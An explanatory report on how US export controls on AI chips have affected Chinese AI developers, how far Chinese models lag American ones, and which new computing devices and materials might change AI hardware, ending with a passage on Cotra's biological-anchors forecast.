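Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the AI chips that Chinese developers can buy, while American developers have faced no such limit. This is the closest thing to an experiment on hardware supply, because a political decision cut the supply and American developers serve as a comparison group. But the experiment is messy. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT one month after the controls began. Chinese developers therefore faced a new American lead just as they lost access to the best chips. The rules also had gaps, and the government kept rewriting them.

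### What the United States restricted

The first rules covered the fastest AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The chip rules applied only to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later, the government closed this loophole. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, officials replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. They also extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to more countries through which chips might reach China.

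Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres there supplied computing power to China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)), but the US government decided not to enforce it.

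In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted renting too. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, those chips would take 52 years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training run.

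Policy on the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, went the other way. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and a January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case licences. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on Chinese shipments at half of what American customers receive. But few chips arrived, because the Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic processors:

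| When | H200s for China |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Washington has approved ten companies, but Nvidia has delivered nothing |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent have received about 10,000 each |
| November 2026 | Several large companies have about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 chips wait in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission |

The first row comes from Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the second from Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, and the third from Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

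The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could do 2 × 10²⁷ operations if they ran together for 100 days at 40% of top speed, four times as many as Grok 4's training run. China's chip shortage in 2026 was therefore partly Beijing's choice, so what happened to Chinese AI that year can't be attributed to American controls alone.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer getting more from fewer chips. One of its methods was to refine mixture of experts, a design that builds a model from specialised sub-networks. DeepSeek-V2, released in 2024, has 236 billion parameters, but a small routing network selects a few sub-networks for each token, so the model uses only 21 billion parameters at a time. The company's previous model used all of its 67 billion parameters for every token. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, V2 needed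 69% fewer operations for each training token. DeepSeek reported a smaller saving in practice of 42.5%, from 300,600 to 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Sending data between sub-networks on different chips probably accounts for some of the difference.

Another method, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the key-value cache, the record of the conversation that fills up a chip's memory. An ordinary model stores two long lists of numbers for every token at every layer, while DeepSeek's models store one short list and reconstruct the long ones from it. DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller than its predecessor's, and that with this and other changes the same hardware could produce up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second. In the later V3 model, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token at one byte per number, compared with 160 for the Llama model in the earlier example.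 The method reduces memory use more than arithmetic, so it mainly makes the model cheaper to run.

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which did arithmetic about as fast as H100s and which Nvidia could legally sell in China until the rules changed in October 2023. V3 became the basis for R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors in American chip companies in January 2025. R1 is good evidence of what a skilled team can do with a modest number of excellent chips. Many people took it as proof that the controls had failed or that chips mattered little, but it is poor evidence for either claim because it doesn't show what such a team could do without those chips.

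### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend chips to answer users' queries. People in the industry blamed unstable operation, slow connections between chips and weaker software. Tom's Hardware describes the same division of labour across Chinese laboratories in August 2026.

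Huawei's chips can train a large model, at least when Huawei uses them. The company reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend processors. That took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times V3's total. Outside users' problems seem to be with reliability and software, which engineers can improve without new physics.

Making enough of the chips is harder, because the United States and its allies withhold the most advanced lithography machines. China's engineers must reinvent equipment that nobody will sell them, which looks much like a breakthrough constraint for China but isn't one for the world, since Dutch and Taiwanese companies already have the methods. The controls restrict who can get existing silicon technology. No Chinese developer has had a fundamentally new device to try, so the episode provides almost no evidence about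 whether the lack of such devices is the main bottleneck.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure a lag as the time since the leading models first did as well as the trailing model does now. Its length depends heavily on which models and tests they choose. Epoch AI compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This only roughly compares China with America, since OpenAI and Google release some open models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. But the strongest open models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, are Chinese.

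Two government bodies have tested Chinese models directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber-attack skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest measures.

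| Measured by | Trailing models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | Capabilities Index | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber-attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
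| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, which is seven months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year. About the same gap separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later. One likely reason for the difference is that this kind of lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, where GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, although the best closed model by then scored 60.

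The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Doubling a four-month gap gives eight months, which matches CAISI's estimate. But groups that run private tests often use outside companies to run the open models, and if those companies run them badly, the gap looks too large.

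UK AISI's range is also a little generous to DeepSeek. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyber-attacks even then. In the same simulation, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

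Researchers disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025. CAISI thinks the general gap is widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind, and the gap shows no clear trend.

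### Why the gap is not larger

A gap of a few months looks small for developers with so much less hardware. According to Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of what Grok 4 used, and it scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had six months earlier. One interpretation is that hardware matters less than most people thought.

At the growth rates given earlier, leading developers' effective compute grows tenfold in about 11.6 months, so a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind. A tenth is a fair guess for some Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lag of four months corresponds to a 2.2-fold deficit in effective compute, and a lag of eight months to a 4.9-fold deficit.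 Chinese developers must therefore be making up a factor of roughly two to four and a half in some other way.

Better research could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too, and methods that help both sides equally don't narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that the companies with the most compute invented many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.

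Learning from American models is a more one-sided advantage. A developer can train a model on text generated by a stronger one, a practice loosely called distillation. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output were enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of the same practice. The smaller models trained on R1's output still did worse than R1 on a set of hard science questions. R1 scored 71.5%, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI's writer guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

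That guess is about as large as the missing factor. If it is right, the gap is small partly because Chinese developers benefit from compute that American companies paid for, so the gap is weak evidence of how far they would get alone.

Chinese developers may also have more chips than the export rules suggest. Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Counting rented chips and older stockpiles as well, the real shortage could be much less than tenfold, and clever methods or distillation would then account for less of the models' performance.

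### What the shortage costs

Chinese developers say a lack of compute holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap with America may be widening. After the November 2026 rule on renting, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". Executives who want more chips have a reason to complain, but DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is harder to dismiss because the company was admitting a weakness in a product it was promoting.

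The compute shortage may harm Chinese laboratories' experiments and customer service more than their finished models, and tests of their best models don't directly measure that harm. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the shortage makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom to try new ideas there.

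Low prices don't rule out a shortage, because they don't show how many customers a company can serve. UK AISI estimates that 100 million tokens in its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Methods that save memory help explain why each answer is cheap.

China also offers a rough test of whether power or chips matter more. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian argues that cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced processors and memory they lack. The extra electricity has not produced a jump in Chinese AI, which suggests that chips are the tighter limit there.

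### Evidence that would settle the matter

An accurate count of the chips each developer uses, including rented and smuggled ones, would show the size of the compute gap. A developer could measure the value of distillation by training the same model twice with the same compute, once with text from American models and once without. Figures on how much compute each company has left for research after serving its customers would show harm from the controls that the lag does not reflect.

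The November 2026 rule may provide some of this evidence. If good methods have kept Chinese models close, the lag should stay at four to eight months even after developers have released the models they trained on rented chips. If rented chips made the difference, the lag should grow towards a year, probably from late 2027. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an estimate of up to nine months.

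American companies are cracking down on distillation at the same time, so a wider gap could come from either change. It would help to compare Chinese companies that own large stocks of chips but lose access to American models' outputs with companies that can still use those outputs but lose access to chips.

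## New materials and new kinds of computing device

Nobody sells a new kind of device that can run a leading AI model, so Chinese developers who could not get enough Nvidia chips turned to Huawei's, which are also silicon. Many laboratories are trying to build such a device. To be useful, it would have to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network, and store or quickly fetch billions of parameters. When headlines describe a new device as 100 or 1,000 times better than a GPU, the figure usually covers a single operation, often on a small problem.

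### Arithmetic inside the memory

An ordinary processor fetches each parameter from memory before using it. An analog in-memory chip does the multiplication where the parameter is stored. Each memory cell represents a parameter by its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages, and by Ohm's law

current = conductance × voltage

The currents from cells on the same wire add up. If two cells have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the wire carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamps, which is the sum of each conductance times its voltage. A grid of cells can multiply a whole table of parameters by a set of inputs in one step, without moving the parameters.

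*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from IBM and Micron that computes inside flash memory. The chip has a layer of control circuits bonded to a stack of flash cells holding 24 million parameters. Each parameter takes four cells, because a conductance cannot be negative and the chip has to subtract one current from another to represent negative values. The results were about as accurate as digital arithmetic with 8-bit inputs and parameters of 3 to 4 bits. An image-recognition network with 11 million parameters scored 95.96% on a standard test, compared with 96.39% in software. On a harder test with 100 kinds of object, accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 79.8% in software.

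The main advance is density. At 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre, a model with 70 billion parameters would fit on about 145 square centimetres, the area of 18 H100 processors. At the density of an earlier IBM chip, which used a different kind of memory, the same model would cover just over a square metre.

The flash chip's advantage in energy efficiency over a GPU depends on how busy the GPU is. The flash chip did up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule, including the conversion between currents and digital numbers. An H100 at top speed does about 2.9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so the flash chip is only 1.5 times as efficient. But in the earlier example, an H100 waiting for memory took 21 milliseconds to produce one user's token, which at 700 watts uses about 15 joules. The flash chip would need 0.03 joules for the same multiplications, about 440 times less. The real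 gap would be smaller, because a waiting GPU draws less than full power and other hardware would have to do the rest of the model's work.

The benefit of analog computing comes from keeping parameters in dense, cheap memory and not moving them, which helps most when few people are using a model at once. The arithmetic itself is not especially efficient. The digital test chip from Dally's group did 96 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, and the most efficient chip in Narayanan and colleagues' own comparison is also digital.

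Several problems must be solved before these chips can go into production. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes one called the "ADC wall". In a network with many layers, the analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) that turn currents back into digital numbers can use more energy and space than the analog arithmetic. No two chips are exactly alike, so a developer has to adjust a trained model for each chip instead of just copying it. The stored values can also drift, which means adjusting the model again.

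Training is even harder, because the standard method sends error signals backwards through the network, and small differences between analog components corrupt them. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative in which the circuit settles twice, once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each parameter then changes according to how the voltage across its own cell differed between the two, but nobody has trained a large language model this way.

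### What "1,000 times faster" refers to

In October 2025, Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* reported that a chip from Peking University was 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia GPUs. The underlying paper, *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes chips that store numbers in cells whose resistance can be set to one of eight levels.

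The operation is matrix inversion, which recovers the inputs of a set of equations from the outputs. One analog circuit computes a rough answer. A second, more precise circuit multiplies that answer by the original matrix to find the error, which the first circuit uses to estimate a correction. Each cycle adds about 3 bits of precision, and after about ten cycles the answer has 24 bits, comparable to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. This is an impressive solution to analog computing's long-standing imprecision.

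The largest matrix in the experiments had 16 rows and 16 columns. For 128 rows, Zuo and colleagues project about 10 times the throughput of a digital processor and 3 to 5 times the energy efficiency, including the converters. The 1,000-fold figure is a best case that assumes larger arrays and faster amplifiers. The throughput comparison is with a single core of an H100, which has 16,896 cores. If speed grows in proportion to the number of cores, as the researchers assume, the whole H100 would still be 17 times as fast as the best case. Their energy comparison does not depend on the number of cores. But language models rely mainly on matrix multiplication, and matrix inversion matters only for some less common training methods.

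In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) propose hardware for attention, the step in which a language model uses the key-value cache to compare the current token with earlier ones. Their design stores the cache as electric charge in small cells that also do the comparison. They estimate that it would be 100 times faster than an H100 GPU and use 70,000 times less energy.

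Those figures include the memory and the conversion of signals, but they cover attention alone, for one token, and come from simulated circuits. The design uses only 3 to 5 bits per number, and the cells lose their charge over milliseconds. Each layer covers only the last 1,024 tokens, far fewer than current chatbots can handle. In simulation, a version of GPT-2 with this attention averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the original. A larger version scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1%, though the researchers attribute the difference to shorter training.

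A device that speeds up one step leaves the others as slow as before. The rule, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time unaffected + share affected ÷ speed-up of that share)

Suppose a device makes matrix multiplication 1,000 times faster, and multiplication takes 60% of the running time. A job that took 100 seconds would then spend 0.06 seconds on multiplication and 40 seconds on everything else. It would run only about 2.5 times faster, and even an infinitely fast device would barely improve on that. If multiplication took 95% of the time, the gain would be about 20-fold. The same arithmetic applies to energy. If attention used a third of a model's energy, a 70,000-fold saving on attention would reduce the total by about a third.

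### Computing with light

A light-based, or photonic, processor represents numbers by the brightness of light. In a common design, each component splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly, and recombines them. The halves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay, so the component lets through a chosen fraction of the light. A component set to 0.5 dims a beam of brightness 0.8 to 0.4, the product of the two numbers. A detector then adds up the light from many beams.

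Two companies described large photonic processors in Nature on the same day in April 2025. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reported that the processors might soon solve specific real-world problems faster and with less energy than conventional computers. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) compare the two processors in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, but they work for Lightelligence, one of the two companies.

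Lightelligence's processor multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix in about 3 nanoseconds, with an accuracy of 7.6 bits. It was about 100 times faster than GPUs at solving Ising problems, which involve finding the lowest-energy arrangement of many magnets that each point up or down. Some scheduling and routing problems take this form, but running a chatbot does not.

Lightmatter's processor is more relevant to AI because it ran standard image and language networks. It has four optical units, each of which handles a 128-by-128 table of numbers. On one image test, it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic without retraining. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second in a format close to 16 bits, using 78 watts of electricity plus 1.6 watts of light, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule. The H100, a GPU released three years earlier, is about 15 times as fast and performs 1.4 trillion operations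 per joule on 16-bit numbers, so the photonic processor uses 1.7 times as much energy per operation.

In Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the company's founder, Nicholas Harris, says "you can build a computer that's not based on transistors". According to the same page, though, the electronic part of the processor has 50 billion transistors. It needs them because light is hard to store. Electronics must hold the parameters, feed them to the optical units and turn the results back into digital numbers. The processor's text-generation test used NanoGPT, a small teaching model, and a short collection of Shakespeare.

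Optical components are also large. Even inside silicon, the light has a wavelength of hundreds of nanometres, so engineers cannot shrink the components to the size of transistors. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026) describes a more recent system with nine inputs and three outputs, enough for 27 multiplications at a time. Liu and colleagues list further obstacles, including manufacturing yield, packaging, noise, and AI software written for digital chips.

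Light may help AI sooner by carrying data than by doing arithmetic. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presents the company's photonic processor as a technology for the future and says today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Optical links between chips would make moving data more efficient, while silicon would still do the arithmetic.

### Brain-inspired chips

Nerve cells communicate in brief pulses and are quiet most of the time. A neuromorphic chip imitates this with many small units, each with its own memory beside it, that send a pulse only when there is a signal to pass on. *A Review of Embedded Artificial Intelligence Research (2023–2026)* explains that such chips save power by computing only when input arrives. The chip in a security camera watching an empty corridor would use very little power.

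Neuromorphic chips have fewer chances to save energy on a language model, which does billions of multiplications for every token regardless of the text. In a 2025 paper, researchers working with Intel's Loihi 2 chip redesigned a language model so that it needed no ordinary matrix multiplication. On Loihi 2, the 370-million-parameter model produced up to three times as many tokens per second as conventional models on a small GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. The result was preliminary, and leading models have hundreds of times more parameters. The comparison also changed both the model and the chip, so it doesn't show how much the chip contributed.

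Such chips do not need new materials. *2D Memory Transistors for Neuromorphic Computing* (2026) attributes the success of the largest ones, which have millions of artificial nerve cells, to the maturity of ordinary silicon manufacturing. The main obstacles are software and the lack of a training method that works as well as the usual one. If pulse-based training began to produce better results than today's neural networks, existing factories could make the hardware.

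Some researchers want hardware that assembles itself. Rager and Webster describe networks of tiny wires that form when someone places a drop of liquid on a surface. The junctions between wires change with use, a little like the connections between nerve cells. This could be cheap, because it doesn't require a modern chip factory. But every network comes out different, and nobody can yet control how its connections change. Rager and Webster expect that an ordinary digital computer would have to train the network.

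### Superconducting logic and thinner transistors

Superconducting circuits represent a 1 as a tiny pulse of magnetic field passing through a Josephson junction, the kind of switch that IBM gave up on in 1983. Switching one takes far less energy than switching a transistor, but the circuit has to stay at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Thermodynamics sets a minimum cost for removing heat:

work per joule removed = (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules

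Real refrigerators need several hundred joules. A superconducting chip therefore has to be several hundred times more efficient than silicon just to break even.

In 2020, a team at Yokohama National University presented a 4-bit processor with about 20,000 junctions, and estimated that the technology could be 80 times as efficient as silicon, even counting the energy used for cooling. Memory remains the bigger problem, as it was for IBM. In 2025, researchers at MIT described a 16-cell superconducting memory with a density of 2.6 million bits per square centimetre. Ordinary DRAM is roughly 10,000 times denser. A cold processor that had to fetch a model's parameters from warm memory would face a worse memory wall than GPUs do.

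Other researchers keep the transistor and replace its silicon. When a silicon channel is only a few nanometres thick, its rough surfaces slow the electrons down. Molybdenum disulphide, a "two-dimensional" material, forms smooth sheets three atoms thick, so the gate can control the whole channel and switch it off cleanly. In Nature in 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai presented a 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. It could run simple programs, but only at thousands of cycles a second, whereas an H100 runs at nearly two billion. The same year, a team at Pennsylvania State University published a simpler computer that combined two two-dimensional materials. Efficient logic needs some transistors that carry negative charge and others that carry positive charge, and one material rarely does both well.

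An H100 has 80 billion transistors, 14 million times as many as the Fudan processor. To close that gap, manufacturers would have to grow flawless sheets of the material across whole wafers and attach metal contacts without losing its advantage. The Fudan team made much of its chip with standard equipment, which is encouraging. Transistors with thinner channels would succeed silicon transistors and be useful for every kind of chip, but they would probably arrive as gradually as past replacements did.

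Carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide, also make fast transistors. The best-known results are a processor with over 14,000 nanotube transistors, built by a team at MIT in 2019, and a small AI processor with 3,000, built by a Peking University team in 2024. But some nanotubes conduct all the time, like wires. If one tube in a million does this and each transistor contains several tubes, a chip with billions of transistors will have thousands of faulty ones. The tubes also have to lie parallel and close together.

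### Devices that use noise

Thermodynamic devices compute with the random fluctuations that most circuits waste energy suppressing. In Nature Communications in 2025, a team from the company Normal Computing described a device that uses eight connected circuits to invert a matrix. The team sets the strength of the connections to match the matrix, adds electrical noise, and measures how the voltages vary together, which gives the inverse. With eight circuits, the device handles matrices of eight rows, which are small enough for a pocket calculator to invert.

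Another company, Extropic, claimed in 2025 that its approach could generate images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. The figure comes from a model of a future chip and a test with tiny pictures of clothing. *Hardware Acceleration of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2026) proposes magnetic memory cells whose natural fluctuations supply random numbers, which ordinary chips spend time and energy producing. The cells could help with problems that need a lot of random sampling. But a language model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations to produce a token and then makes one random choice, so generating random numbers more efficiently would save it almost no time or energy.

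Quantum computers are not a general substitute either. Their known large speed-ups apply to particular problems, such as factoring large numbers (the example Ulmann and colleagues give), and nobody has shown a comparable gain for running neural networks.

### What manufacturers already plan

Chipmakers are working on less dramatic changes that would reach billions of chips. The table shows the gains manufacturers claim for each of their technologies over the one it replaces.

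| Change | How it works | Promised gain | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked-sheet transistors | The gate surrounds several thin sheets of silicon, so less current leaks | 25–30% less power at the same speed (TSMC, "2 nm") | In production since late 2025 |
| Power from the back | Power wires move behind the transistors, leaving the front for signals | 15–20% less power at the same speed (TSMC) | From about 2026 |
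| Next-generation lithography | Larger optics focus the same ultraviolet light more sharply | Details 1.7 times finer, up to 2.9 times as many transistors per area (ASML) | Late 2020s |
| Transistors on top of each other | The two types of transistor share one spot instead of lying side by side | Circuits 30–50% smaller (Intel) | 2030s |
| HBM4 | Twice as many connections per memory stack | About 2 terabytes a second per stack, up from 1.2 | 2026 |

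These gains are small compared with a headline claim of a 1,000-fold improvement, but they apply to all the logic on a chip and need no new software. They also compound from one generation to the next. TSMC promises that its "1.4 nm" chips, due in 2028, will use up to 30% less power than its "2 nm" ones. Together, the two generations would roughly halve the energy of each operation compared with the "3 nm" chips of 2023. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has in the past, it would rise 3.6-fold over those five years. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that gain would come from manufacturing, and the rest would have to come from chip design.

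Beckmann's argument for materials is strongest here. Stacked sheets need films that coat every side of a gap a few nanometres wide, and finer lithography needs chemicals that react to less light. If suppliers failed to develop these materials, the plans in the table would be delayed and AI would lose part of a steady improvement in chips.

### Could AI find the materials sooner?

If AI could find new materials quickly, a materials shortage might not last long. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal will be stable. It proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to make. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, which suggests that the predictions are informative.

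In the same issue of Nature, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and identify the products with X-rays. Software then chooses the next recipe. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Chemists have disputed both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known crystals, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Software had often predicted a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions, but the robots had probably made a known version with the metals mixed at random.

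The same problem came up again in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with requested properties, and its developers asked for one with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made the suggested compound and measured 169, a good result for a first attempt. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was the disordered form of one reported in 1972 and was already in MatterGen's training data. On productivity, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that an AI tool had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials, but in 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

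AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that optimists cite, predicts the shapes of proteins, but it had the advantage of learning from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades and stored in a common format. Proteins are also unusually easy to describe. Each is a chain made from 20 kinds of building block, the order of the blocks largely determines its shape, and every cell makes proteins in basically the same way.

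Materials lack most of these advantages. The same elements can form a good film or a useless one depending on how they were heated, in what order and on what surface. Important features range in size from the spacing of atoms to cracks a centimetre long. Measurements from different laboratories are hard to combine because vacuum chambers get dirty and instruments drift. Many researchers therefore train models on calculated properties, but a standard method wrongly treats germanium, the semiconductor in the first transistors, as a metal. Chipmakers probably have the best data on chip materials, but they keep it secret.

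Chip materials may be especially difficult. GNoME predicts the properties of perfect crystals, whereas a transistor depends on layers a few atoms thick and the boundaries between them. Some companies, including Krause's Radical AI, are building automated laboratories to make and measure many samples under the same conditions. These laboratories could produce the missing data, though that may take many years. Manufacturers would then have to fit each new material into a process with hundreds of steps. Past advances took from two to more than thirty years to move from the laboratory to volume production.

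If AI became good enough to shorten all of this, that would weaken the claim that progress in AI depends on new materials, because the AI would have reached that level on existing hardware.

### Running AI for everyone

The best argument for a new device is that it could reduce the cost of using AI widely. Ulmann and colleagues report that running trained models can account for more than 90% of their total energy and cost at scale. Running a model is also the task best suited to analog memory, because the model's parameters stay fixed during use.

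In the earlier example, 100 million AI engineers need 1,000 processors each. If these were H100s, they would draw 70 terawatts, about 20 times the world's present electricity output, and cost $3,000 trillion. A device that did 100 times as much work for the same power and price would cut the power to a fifth of the world's electricity output and the cost to $30 trillion, about a year's output of the US economy. At the past rate of improvement, silicon would become 100 times as efficient as the H100 in about 2040. A new device that arrived in the early 2030s could bring widespread use forward by several years.

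A new device would have to be cheap as well as efficient, because AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use. This favours designs based on technology that factories already mass-produce, such as flash memory, over ones that need lasers or liquid helium.

How much a new kind of computing device would matter depends on how much hardware each AI needs. If one processor could run an AI that does an engineer's work, 100 million such AIs would use about 2% of the world's electricity, and the ordinary chips to run them would cost about $3 trillion. If each AI needed 1,000 processors, companies might build the first ones on silicon years before most people could afford to use them.

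## Models of what slower hardware growth would do to AI timelines

Forecasters have built models that use growth in computing power to predict when advanced AI will arrive. These models also give a rough estimate of how long a hardware slowdown would delay it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's. According to Epoch AI's visual summary, she treated compute as a key bottleneck. She estimated how much training compute TAI would need with 2020 methods, using comparisons that ranged from the computation a brain performs in one lifetime to the computation involved in evolving brains. She then assumed that better algorithms would lower the requirement, while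 cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would raise the amount a developer could afford. In her model, TAI becomes affordable in the year when the two amounts meet.

Cotra assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. After that, she expected hardware prices to halve and spending to double every 2.5 years, so the largest run would grow only 1.7-fold a year, compared with the four- to fivefold a year at which training compute has been growing.

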